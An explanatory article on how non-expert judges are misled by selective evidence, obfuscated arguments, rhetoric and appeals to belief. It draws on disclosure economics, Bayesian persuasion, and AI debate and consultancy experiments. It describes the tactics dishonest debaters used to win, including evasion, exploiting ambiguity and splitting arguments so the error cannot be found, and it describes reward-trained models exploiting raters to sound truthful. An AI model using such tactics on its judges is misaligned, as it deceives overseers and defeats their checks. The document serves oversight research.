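# How persuasive but misleading arguments mislead non-expert judges, and how experiments measure it

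## What a non-expert judge is, and how a convincing argument can be false

A non-expert judge is a person or AI model that must decide which answer to a question is right without the knowledge, skill or documents needed to check it. The judge relies on advocates, who are people or AI models that argue for one answer whether or not it is true. The expertise gap is the knowledge, skill or documents that the advocates have and the judge lacks. When the gap is wide, the judge can choose a false answer because an advocate argued for it well. Philosophers, lawyers, economists and psychologists have long studied how this happens, and AI researchers have started to more recently.

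The question goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, named the modern version the novice/2-expert problem. Two people who claim expertise contradict each other, and a layperson with no opinion worth relying on has to decide which to believe. Goldman assumes that the layperson lacks the time, money or ability to learn the field before deciding.

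Suppose a bridge has collapsed and two engineers testify about the cause, one blaming a faulty weld and the other an overloaded deck. A juror can follow both accounts but cannot recalculate the stresses. Saks (2023), in *Expert Evidence*, calls this the "expert dilemma" and credits its best-known statement to the American judge Learned Hand. Hand observed in 1901 that jurors need an expert because they are incompetent to assess the matter themselves, which leaves them badly placed to choose between two experts. Professional judges face much the same difficulty. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes one who admitted that he and his colleagues, largely untrained in science, must still settle disputes among well-credentialed scientists.

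A patient who reads online that a new treatment works may be in a worse position than the juror, who hears from the other engineer too. The patient has only one article, and its author chose which trials to mention.

People who judge an AI system's answers are in a similar position to the patient. A language model is an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, including answers to questions. To improve those answers, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then adjust the language model to make it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

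This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits it with large gains in helpfulness and truthfulness. It is now one of several training stages. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it alongside a newer method that rewards a model for answers in domains where correctness can be verified. Many requests fall outside those domains. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A person who does not understand the science can still be asked to rate the report, and the rating will still shape the model.

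Expertise gaps also differ in kind. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the advocates have read a story and the judge has not. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs a strong model as advocate with laypeople or weaker models as judges, and mentions access to tools as a further kind of gap. The difference matters because a judge who lacks a document can simply be given it, whereas a layperson given a full proof in advanced mathematics still cannot check it. Goldman calls a claim "esoteric" when the novice cannot establish whether it is true, and he separates claims the novice does not understand from claims the novice understands but cannot check. Statements about an unread story are in plain English and can be checked by people who have read it, while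 a layperson often can neither understand nor check the statements in the proof.

### Approval and truth

People easily confuse a judge's approval of an argument, which a vote, rating or verdict records, with the truth of its conclusion. Whether the conclusion is true depends on the ground truth, the correct answer, which the judge by definition does not have. A persuasive argument for a false answer can look the same to the judge as one for a true answer. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs questions with known answers and has to hide those answers from the judge.

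A non-expert's approval of an argument is still some evidence that its conclusion is true. Goldman argues that a novice who cannot assess experts' arguments directly can draw inferences from how they debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves rebuttals unanswered, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more and is therefore probably right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification, but he warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Saks is more pessimistic and regards relying on a witness's credibility as largely an illusion. Their disagreement is over how closely skill in argument follows knowledge of the subject. The two may go together fairly well among scientists arguing over their own work, but the link weakens when advocates practise winning as a skill in itself or are selected for it.

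Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that the human ratings used to train models can reflect an answer's length, its persuasiveness or its agreement with the rater's own views. Michael and colleagues argue that if raters cannot distinguish true answers from false ones, training will produce models that merely sound truthful. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because training reinforces whatever raters approve, including answers they approve by mistake. Here, "judge exploitation" means that a system gains approval through those mistakes rather than through better answers. Carro and colleagues call the same failure "judge hacking".

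### An invented example

Here is an invented case. A judge has to answer a question about a short story that she has not read: why did the lighthouse lamp go out on the night a fishing boat struck the rocks? One answer is that Maren, the keeper, put the lamp out to drown her brother, who was aboard. The other is that the lamp ran out of oil. An advocate with the full text argues for the first answer and supplies two quotations, both copied word for word:

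- "I hope the sea takes him," Maren told the baker.
- At nine the lamp went dark. There was nobody on the rock but Maren.

The judge now has a motive and an opportunity, and she picks the first answer. The advocate has left out a third passage:

- The supply boat was ten days late. Maren shook the last can over the dying flame, and it was empty.

That passage shows that the oil is the correct answer. Checking both quotations against the story would have confirmed that they were accurate. The judge's mistake was in the conclusion she drew from them, which seemed safe only because she did not know what else the story contained.

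### Four ways to mislead

The advocate in the example used selective evidence, which is true evidence chosen because it favours one side, with the rest left out. The method also works with images. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, built a game in which two players see an image and reveal single pixels to a judge who cannot see it. The players cannot lie about a pixel, but a dishonest player can pick pixels that make the image look like something else. Lawyers can select witnesses in a similar way. As Saks observes, if one expert does not see the case as counsel would like, another may, so a jury can hear a sincere opinion that reached the courtroom only because it suited the party paying for it. He adds that the problem is worse when only one side can find experts of a certain kind, because the lack of disagreement makes it seem that there is nothing to disagree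 about. Checking each item more carefully does not protect the judge, because each item is sound. She would have to ask what is missing, which in the lighthouse case means thinking of the oil before anyone has mentioned it.

An advocate can also hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose the lighthouse advocate drops the quotations and instead calculates Maren's oil supply from the deliveries since spring, the length of each night, the lamp's hourly consumption and an allowance for spillage. After forty steps, one of them wrong, he concludes that the last can must have been half full. Irving and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. They hope that an opponent will name the faulty lemma and that the two sides will then narrow the dispute to one inference simple enough for the judge to check. This requires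 an opponent who knows where the error is. In an obfuscated argument, neither the advocate nor the judge can feasibly locate it. If the story lacked the line about the empty can, an honest opponent might be sure from the rest of the plot that the total was wrong and still be unable to say which step was at fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes obfuscated arguments more loosely, as persuasive but difficult for the judge to evaluate. The stricter definition is worth keeping because a well-informed opponent may still be able to refute an argument that baffles only the judge.

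Rhetoric changes how an argument reads without adding evidence. Liu and colleagues, who study debates about detective stories, identify four weaknesses in judges that it can exploit. Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one hears first. Verbosity bias is the tendency to mistake length for quality, and pro-jargon bias the tendency to mistake technical or legal language for rigour. The fourth is a tendency to overlook logical fallacies, such as concluding that one event caused another because it came earlier. An advocate against Maren could exploit all four by opening with the word "murder", calling her remark to the baker "a declaration of intent antecedent to the act", restating the motive over several paragraphs, and claiming that the quarrel caused the darkness because it came first. An alert opponent can point out that last error in a sentence, which distinguishes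 it from an obfuscated argument. Honest advocates can use rhetoric too. Jargon and padding can win approval for the empty oil can as well as for the murder, so they don't help a judge tell which answer is true.

An advocate can also exploit the judge's own intuitions and beliefs. A reader who expects stories about feuding siblings to end in revenge needs little persuading about Maren. Michael and colleagues' classification of judges' mistakes includes cases where the dishonest debater plays to the judge's false intuition. Outside fiction, the beliefs are often firmer. Carro and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks that supersonic aircraft never existed. That person will more readily accept that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research than that it restrained an existing market, and an advocate for the research story can build on the belief. Psychologists use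 the term belief bias for the tendency to evaluate an argument by its fit with prior beliefs rather than its logic. Irving and colleagues point out that an honest opponent's rebuttal may rest on premises that both advocates accept and the judge does not. Because this judge is mistaken as well as uninformed, supplying the missing fact may not be enough.

Real arguments mix these methods. Michael and colleagues allow several labels for a single mistaken judgment, and even the two quotations about Maren were persuasive partly because most readers already connect a motive with guilt.

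### Debate and consultancy

Researchers mostly study this problem using two formats. In a debate, two debaters argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. Because only one debater can win, each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The proposal is based on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

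In that original design, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to defend a falsehood. In experiments, however, researchers usually assign one advocate the true answer and the other a false one, to test whether the honest advocate wins against a determined opponent. When the judge cannot see the source, researchers also need some evidence that the advocates cannot fake. Michael and colleagues highlight verbatim quotations in the transcript, so the judge can trust that they are accurate but must still work out what they prove. AI researchers sometimes also use "debate" for a method in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. That method is meant to improve the models' answers, and it has no separate judge to persuade.

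In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate, the consultant, who argues for the true answer in half the cases and for the false one in the other half. In the version Michael and colleagues introduced, the judge can question the consultant over several rounds and decides when to stop. They double the consultant's length limits so that a round contains as much argument as a round of debate. A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in either format, so the two formats can be compared.

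Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human ratings. A rater, like the judge in a consultancy, deals with a single source that knows more and may be unreliable. The two situations differ because a consultant on the false side is trying to deceive, and because a trained model may well be right more than half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a variant in which nobody assigns the expert a side, which is closer to how people ordinarily use an AI system.

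The lighthouse case would go differently in the two formats. In a consultancy, the judge might think to ask whether the lamp had fuel, and a dishonest consultant could reply with another genuine quotation, perhaps one about a full delivery in spring. In a debate, the opponent would quote the line about the empty can, which would seriously weaken the murder theory. An opponent helps less against the forty-step calculation, unless he can find the bad step. He may also do little to persuade a judge who is already certain that Maren did it.

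## Theory: how true but selected evidence misleads

The judge in the lighthouse case went wrong because she treated the advocate's two chosen quotations as a fair sample of the story. She might have asked why the advocate showed her those two and no others. Under some conditions, a judge who asks this can infer everything the advocate knows. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved this for what he called a persuasion game, in which an interested party tries to influence a decision by choosing what information to provide.

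His main example is a salesman facing a buyer who cannot observe a product's quality. The better she thinks the product is, the more she buys, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity sold. He has several pieces of data and may report or conceal any of them. He may also be vague, for instance by claiming only that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard, but whatever he reports must be true.

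### How scepticism forces disclosure

Suppose furnaces have quality scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each salesman can prove the score of the model he sells. If every salesman kept quiet, a buyer would expect a 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing their scores. Once they do, silence can only come from a 1, 2 or 3, and the buyer lowers her estimate for silent salesmen to 2. Now salesmen with a 3 gain by showing their scores too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so salesmen with a 2 also speak. In the end, only salesmen with a 1 stay silent, and the buyer can infer their score. Economists call this process unravelling.

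Milgrom's proof covers any kind of data. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will be vague only if that leaves the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would. If θ is quality, x is the data and r(x) is the salesman's report, then E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every possible x, where E is the buyer's best estimate. But a buyer who understands how salesmen behave must be right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average. Since her estimates are never too low and are right on average, none can be too high. The salesman may still leave out details, but none that would have changed the purchase.

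Milgrom calls this buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as unfavourable as it could be. More generally, a sceptical judge allows for an advocate having chosen the evidence, while a trusting judge treats it as though nobody had chosen it. Unravelling does not help a trusting judge, because an advocate loses nothing by withholding unfavourable evidence from her.

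### Where the argument breaks down

The proof depends on strong assumptions. The advocate must be unable to lie, which Milgrom thinks is reasonable where a demonstration can verify the data or where truth-in-advertising laws apply. Communication must cost nothing. The judge must also be able to tell when the advocate is holding something back. Milgrom concedes that his model takes this to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

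Without that last assumption, silence is ambiguous. Suppose that half of all furnaces are good and half are bad, and that half of all salesmen have a test result, regardless of which kind they sell. Salesmen with good results show them. Those with bad results stay silent, and the buyer can't tell them from salesmen who have no result. Of every four salesmen, on average, one shows a good result and three are silent, and one of those three has a good furnace. A buyer who meets silence should therefore put the chance of a good furnace at one in three. If she knew that every salesman had a result, she would put it at zero.

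Non-expert judges have particular difficulty noticing omissions. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model with the lower projected lifetime cost. A buyer could check every figure on such a chart and still not know which other comparisons the salesman could have made.

The judge also has to know which side the missing information is likely to favor. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that this condition can fail when products have several attributes and buyers want different things. Firms with good products, as well as firms with bad ones, may then choose not to disclose their quality even if disclosure is free, so a buyer who assumed the worst about every silent firm would sometimes be wrong.

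In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) review evidence that unravelling often does not happen in real markets. They think this creates a need for third parties, such as hospital raters and consumer magazines, to measure and publish quality. Sellers may have reasons for silence that the simple model leaves out, or buyers may be less sceptical than the model requires. Experimenters have tested the second possibility directly.

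### When an opponent can replace scepticism

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that whether competition between advocates brings out all the relevant information depends on the judge and on what the advocates want. A judge who reasons strategically, and who knows both what information matters and what the advocates want, may not need competition, because she can make a lone advocate disclose the information. For a judge without that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be if the advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed.

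Suppose two advocates want opposite verdicts, and a trusting judge who has seen some of the evidence is leaning one way. If the rest of the evidence would change her mind, it would move her towards the verdict that one of the advocates wants, so that advocate has a reason to produce it. The judge does not have to suspect anything or know what to ask for. But this works only if the advocate has the missing evidence, can prove that it is genuine, and has room to present it.

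Advocates can compete without being opposed in this way. For example, salesmen from rival furnace makers will expose each other's fuel costs, but neither gains by telling the customer that her house needs insulation more than it needs a furnace. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that in some settings the judge can decide well only if the advocates compete and the judge is sceptical.

### A worked example with ten findings

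Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and ten findings bear on it. Each finding supports the claim with probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Four of the findings support the claim and six oppose it.

Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, each supporting finding multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each opposing finding multiplies them by 3/7. The four supporting findings cancel four of the six opposing ones, so the odds become (3/7)², or 9 to 49. A judge who sees all ten findings should therefore put the probability at about 16%.

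Now suppose an advocate for the claim can show only three findings, and he picks three that support it. A trusting judge multiplies the odds by 7/3 three times, reaches 343 to 27, and is about 93% sure of a claim that is probably false.

A sceptical judge who knows that the advocate picked three findings from ten learns only that at least three of the ten support the claim. That would happen with probability 0.998 if the claim were true and 0.617 if it were false, so she puts the probability that the claim is true at about 62%. Milgrom also analyses this situation, in a version of his game where the buyer can take in only a limited number of findings. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If each finding can only support or oppose the claim, the judge learns nothing about the other seven from this inference.

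Her estimate of 62% is sound, because the claim is true in 62% of the cases where an advocate can fill three places with supporting findings, and she cannot tell this case from the others. But the claim is false in this case, and she still thinks it is more likely true than false.

Without the limit, a sceptical judge would do much better against the same advocate. If he showed only three findings, she would assume that the other seven opposed the claim and put its probability at about 3%. He would therefore show the fourth supporting finding too, which would raise her estimate to 16%. Hiding the six opposing findings would not help him, because she would assume they opposed the claim anyway. A trusting judge would do worse without the limit, because the fourth supporting finding would raise her estimate to 97%.

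Adding an opponent changes the trusting judge's estimate most. If each side may show three findings, she sees three for and three against, and returns to 50%. The sceptical judge also ends at 50%, because both sides are as likely to have at least three findings when the claim is true as when it is false. If each side may show as many findings as it likes, the opponent shows all six opposing findings and both judges end at 16%.

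The table also shows the judge's accuracy over many such claims, half of them true, when the judge picks the answer that seems more likely and guesses at random if both seem equally likely.

| Who may show what | Trusting judge's belief here | Sceptical judge's belief here | Trusting judge's accuracy | Sceptical judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advocate, three findings | 93% | 62% | 51% | 69% |
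| One advocate, no limit | 97% | 16% | 51% | 90% |
| Two advocates, three findings each | 50% | 50% | 69% | 69% |
| Two advocates, no limit | 16% | 16% | 90% | 90% |

With a limit of three items per side, adding an opponent raises the trusting judge's accuracy from 51% to 69% but leaves the sceptical judge's at 69%. When both sides present three items, the sceptical judge has to guess. If she had heard only the advocate, she would have accepted the claim in those cases and been right just as often. Her accuracy rises to 90% only when the limit is removed.

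Equal limits on length can therefore hide an imbalance in the evidence. If each side shows three findings, the judge can't tell whether the ten findings split three to seven, seven to three or anywhere in between, although the full evidence would put the claim's probability anywhere from 3% to 97%. In the original case, a limit of six would have let each side show all its findings. With a limit of five, the advocate would run out after four while the opponent showed five. A trusting judge would then lower the claim's probability to 30%, while a sceptical judge who knew that there were ten findings would infer that the tenth favoured the opponent and reach 16%.

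Limits on how much debaters may quote can still be justified, because a judge has limited time and attention. They also do less harm when a single item can settle the question. An opponent who may quote only once can still use the line about the empty oil can. Limits are more dangerous when the answer depends on weighing many small findings, as it often does in medicine. Researchers who set such limits should therefore consider which kind of evidence their questions involve.

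### Misleading policymakers with genuine studies

As research on a question accumulates, an advocate can keep selecting from it for years. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to test whether promoting other people's genuine results is enough to mislead policymakers.

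In the model, a community of scientists compares two treatments. Treatment A works half the time, which everyone knows. Treatment B works slightly more often, perhaps 55% of the time, but the scientists are unsure whether it is slightly better or slightly worse than A. In each round, every scientist who currently favours B tries it a fixed number of times. The scientists share their results with some or all of their colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policymakers run no trials. They begin sceptical of B and hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees every result but passes on only those that favour A.

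Weatherall and colleagues looked at simulation runs in which all the scientists became more than 99% sure of the truth. Without the propagandist, policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. When the propagandist was present, policymakers became nearly certain under many settings that the worse treatment was better, even though nobody had falsified a result and the scientists had published everything.

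The propagandist uses trials that mislead by chance. If B works 55% of the time, about 26% of ten-patient trials will show fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists testing B will produce about five misleading trials a round. The share falls to about 13% with 100 patients per trial and to below 0.1% with 1,000. Larger trials therefore protected policymakers in the simulations, as did a bigger difference between the treatments.

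Policymakers also did better when they listened to more of the scientists. But adding scientists to the field often made policymakers do worse if each still listened to the same number. The extra trials gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from, and no one told policymakers about the other new trials.

Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war between scientists and a propagandist over a policymaker's belief in B. On average, her belief after each round is her previous belief multiplied by two factors, one above 1 for the scientists she hears directly and one below 1 for the propagandist. If the product of the two factors is below 1, a longer scientific dispute takes her further from the truth, even though it can help the scientists avoid settling on the wrong answer too early.

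Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a propagandist who pays for his own trials and publishes only those that favour A. With enough money for 1,000 patients, he does best to run 1,000 trials of one patient each. If B works 55% of the time, he can report about 450 patients for whom B failed and none for whom it worked. A single trial of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour B, leaving him nothing to publish. The researchers still think sharing other people's results is often the better strategy, because it costs less and is harder to detect.

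Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, policymakers get all their information from a reporter who tries to be fair by presenting one result for each side every round. This balanced reporting never made their beliefs more accurate than reporting two results at random, and often made them much less accurate. As in the debate with three findings each, equal space hides how many results support each side. The policymakers still moved slowly towards the truth, because results in the model vary in strength and those favouring B were stronger on average.

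Weatherall and colleagues present their policymakers as rational, but these policymakers are trusting judges, because they apply Bayes' rule to each of the propagandist's results as though he had picked it at random. They can also count a result twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the pattern remained, but the propagandist had less influence, especially over policymakers who listened to many scientists. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers might protect themselves by allowing for filtered evidence, as a sceptical judge does, but warn that some sensible-looking rules for handling unreliable sources lead to lasting polarisation. They also accept that a model alone cannot establish what happened in the tobacco case, and they rely on historians for that.

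### Steering a judge who sees everything

An advocate can also influence what researchers find. Weatherall and colleagues describe a case from Holman and Bruner involving drugs meant to prevent heart failure. The industry funded studies of whether the drugs reduced irregular heartbeats, and by that measure the drugs worked well. Later studies that counted deaths showed that the drugs substantially increased the risk of death. A doctor who had read every one of the earlier studies could still have prescribed them.

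*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls an investigation can sway even a judge who reasons perfectly. In the paper's example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. She cares equally about avoiding wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

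The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones then get a guilty result. A guilty result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts all 60.

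The judge gets 70 of the 100 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and they do, because she is at 50% in 60 cases and at zero in the other 40. The prosecutor benefits because she convicts once her belief in guilt reaches 50%. He raises it to just that level for as many defendants as possible, and he loses nothing by making her certain that the remaining 40 are innocent, since she would have acquitted them anyway.

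Milgrom's salesman already has his data and chooses what to show, so a sceptical buyer can infer that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and always reports its result, so the judge has no omission to be sceptical about. Her belief is also accurate, since a guilty result does mean a 50% chance of guilt. But she is less informed than she could be, because a better investigation was possible and the prosecutor did not want it.

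The prosecutor's plan depends on knowing how likely the judge thinks guilt is before the investigation. If she believed that only 25% of defendants were guilty, a guilty result from the same investigation would raise her belief in a defendant's guilt to only about 44%, and she would convict nobody. To persuade her, he would need an investigation that cleared two-thirds of the innocent instead of four-sevenths. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) analyzes a prosecutor who is too inexperienced to know how common guilt is and faces a judge who does know.

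## Theory and early trials: false arguments whose error cannot be located

An obfuscated argument contains an error that neither the debaters nor the judge can locate. It can mislead the judge even when she sees every step and an honest opposing debater helps her. This challenges the premise of debate that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the premise holds in a given setting.

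Their main reason for optimism is that a debate need not cover a whole argument. Suppose an advocate gives the wrong number of primes below one million. The opponent asks for separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If these add up to the wrong total, at least one is wrong, and the opponent says which. The advocate then splits that half in two, and so on. After about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check the addition and whether that number is prime.

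Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to quick checks could in principle settle any problem in the class PSPACE through a debate, including problems that would take impossibly long to solve directly. The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly.

### What the premise requires

With real debaters, the opponent has to know which half of the argument contains the error. In the example, the opponent must also be able to count primes. The debaters should also be about equally skilled, because a much stronger liar may tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

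The judge has to understand the last disputed step and let it decide the debate. This may feel unnatural, because competitive debaters lose credit for leaving points unanswered, while here exposing one flaw is meant to be enough. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge might overlook the flaw if the liar's other points persuaded her. The rule also needs adjusting when a conclusion rests on many weak pieces of evidence, since one bad piece may not matter much. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack it only if that confidence is too high.

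These conditions are easier to meet for some questions than others. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or comparing two immigration policies, where a compelling lie may defeat the correct answer.

Irving and colleagues tested the premise with their pixel game, in which a program judged images of handwritten digits. Shown six random pixels, the program identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest and a dishonest player chose the pixels, the judge reached the right answer for 88.9% of the images, even though the honest player had to beat all nine possible false digits. The liar had to name a false digit before the game began, and without that rule the figure fell to 74.4%. Both players were programs that simulated thousands of possible continuations before each move, so unlike people arguing in words, they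 came close to the perfect play that the theory assumes.

### Trials with people at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI tried debate with human debaters and judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare the problem to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Two people who understood the physics debated each question, one arguing honestly for the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

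The trials were informal. Barnes told the interviewer Daniel Filan in 2021 that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for them, and that she and her colleagues had been fiddling around with the rules to see how people could exploit them. The trials can therefore show that a tactic works, but not reliably how often it would work.

At first the debaters exchanged free text in statements of up to 350 characters, and paid online workers read the transcripts, many of them in a rush. The team then brought in more capable judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In later trials with online workers, the team selected people who answered every question correctly on a short reasoning test but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument without already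 knowing the answer.

Dishonest debaters often won by evasion. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest one pretended not to understand the question and asked a question of their own. Judges found it hard to track which questions a debater had answered.

Another tactic was to divide the problem in a misleading way and then make only true claims about the parts. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this division than when they presented their own case.

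Debaters also exploited ambiguity. Concepts unfamiliar to the judge are hard to explain precisely in 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. In the ice-cube puzzle, for example, a debater might say that "the ice" displaces a certain amount of water, then later count the air bubble as part of the ice or not, depending on which helped their argument.

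### Rules against evasion and ambiguity

To stop evasion, the team replaced free conversation with rounds. Each debater supported an answer with two to four short claims, and the other raised objections. Each later round dealt with only one disputed objection, until the judge decided the whole debate on the last and narrowest dispute. To be cautious, the team let the dishonest debater choose which dispute to pursue.

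In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a further rule against misleading frameworks. A debater could make the next round about whether the opponent's claims, taken together, supported the answer. This let an honest debater accept every claim and still challenge the conclusion.

Narrower disputes made ambiguity a bigger problem, because more depended on the exact meaning of a few words. The team responded with cross-examination. If the debater is an AI system, one can save a copy of it when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy, which does not know how the debate has gone since. In the ice-cube debate, the opponent could ask it whether "the ice" included the bubble. If a liar has fixed every meaning in advance, the honest debater has a definite argument to attack. Otherwise, the liar's answers will tend to conflict with later claims, and the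 honest debater can quote them to the judge. The effect is similar to making the liar in the pixel game name a digit at the start.

The team could not save a copy of a human debater, so they used substitutes. In one, a teammate who had read the debate only up to the disputed statement answered questions about it. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice.

### A hundred steps and one error

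Under these rules, a debater who could not point to a flaw in an argument had to accept it as sound. Dishonest debaters could exploit this with obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano report that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is false, and the conclusion depends on all of them. If the opponent can always say which half contains the error, seven rounds are enough to find it, because the number of suspect steps falls from 100 to 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1.

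If nobody knows which half contains the error, every choice is a guess, and seven guesses lead to the false step only about 1% of the time. The judge would do equally well by checking one step at random. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also says that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess. To have a 90% chance of finding the error, the judge would have to check 90 of the 100 steps, so the debate would save her very little work.

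A dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is. In a version of the lighthouse story without the line about the empty can, the debater has to defend the false claim that the lamp still had oil at nine o'clock. He picks a related statement that is about as likely to be true as false, such as that the can was at least half full at dusk. He then claims both that this statement is true and that this much oil would have lasted past nine. Since the lamp was dry by nine, at least one of these claims is false, but his opponent can't tell which. He can defend each claim in the same way, by splitting it into two more.

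Barnes and Christiano work out a version in formal logic in which exactly one claim is false, however many times the liar repeats the split, and each claim is equally likely to be the false one. Seven rounds of splitting produce 128 claims, so each has a better than 99% chance of being true.

### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

A judge who rejected every long argument that could fail at a single step could also reject sound ones. Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest arguments for physics questions in steps that a layperson could check. One had around 30 claims when less than half complete, and an error in any of a large number of them could have undermined the whole argument. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Even a judge who is 99%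 sure of each of 100 independent steps should be only about 37% sure that they are all correct.

The opponent's objection does not help the judge either. An honest opponent of an obfuscated argument says that it must contain a mistake but that he cannot find it, and a dishonest opponent of a sound argument can say the same.

Suppose that half of the 100-step arguments a judge hears are sound and half contain one hidden error. If she checks a random step and finds it correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 50.25%. After ten correct steps, it is only about 53%. She is right half the time whether she accepts all such arguments, including the obfuscated ones, or rejects them all, along with every true answer that depends on one.

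The judge could do better if she knew that the opponent would have found an error if there had been one. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two primes nobody can feasibly find. A liar arguing that it is prime can claim that it has no factors below some chosen size and none above it. One claim must be false, but an opponent who could say which would be well on the way to factoring the number. The honest debater can instead use a standard test that shows a number is not prime without finding its factors, and give a proof that the test works. The liar can reply that this proof must contain an error that he cannot find. But the honest debater may convince the judge that mistakes in a short proof are much easier to find than factors of a huge number, so the liar's failure to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there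 isn't one.

For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA example to cause trouble in a real debate. They are more worried about physics, where a debater may distrust an argument because of experience with many similar problems but be unable to explain why to a layperson. Their evidence is limited because they had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see whether they could find the errors.

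Another option is to make the advocate write out the complete argument in steps that people can check. The opponent reads all of it and points to one faulty step, and the judge checks that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, explains that lying is then provably harder than refuting a lie. However, the complete argument may be far too long to write, even when an AI system can answer the question quickly using shortcuts learned in training. If the advocate summarises parts of the argument and expands only those that the opponent challenges, the opponent again has to know which part contains the error.

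The post also discusses making the advocate prove that it can solve problems like those in its argument. The opponent would set a similar problem whose solution he already knows. In the RSA case, he could multiply two large primes and ask the advocate which range the factors lie in. If the advocate fails, the judge has reason to distrust similar claims about RSA-2048. This works in only some of the cases the post considers.

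### Prover-estimator debate

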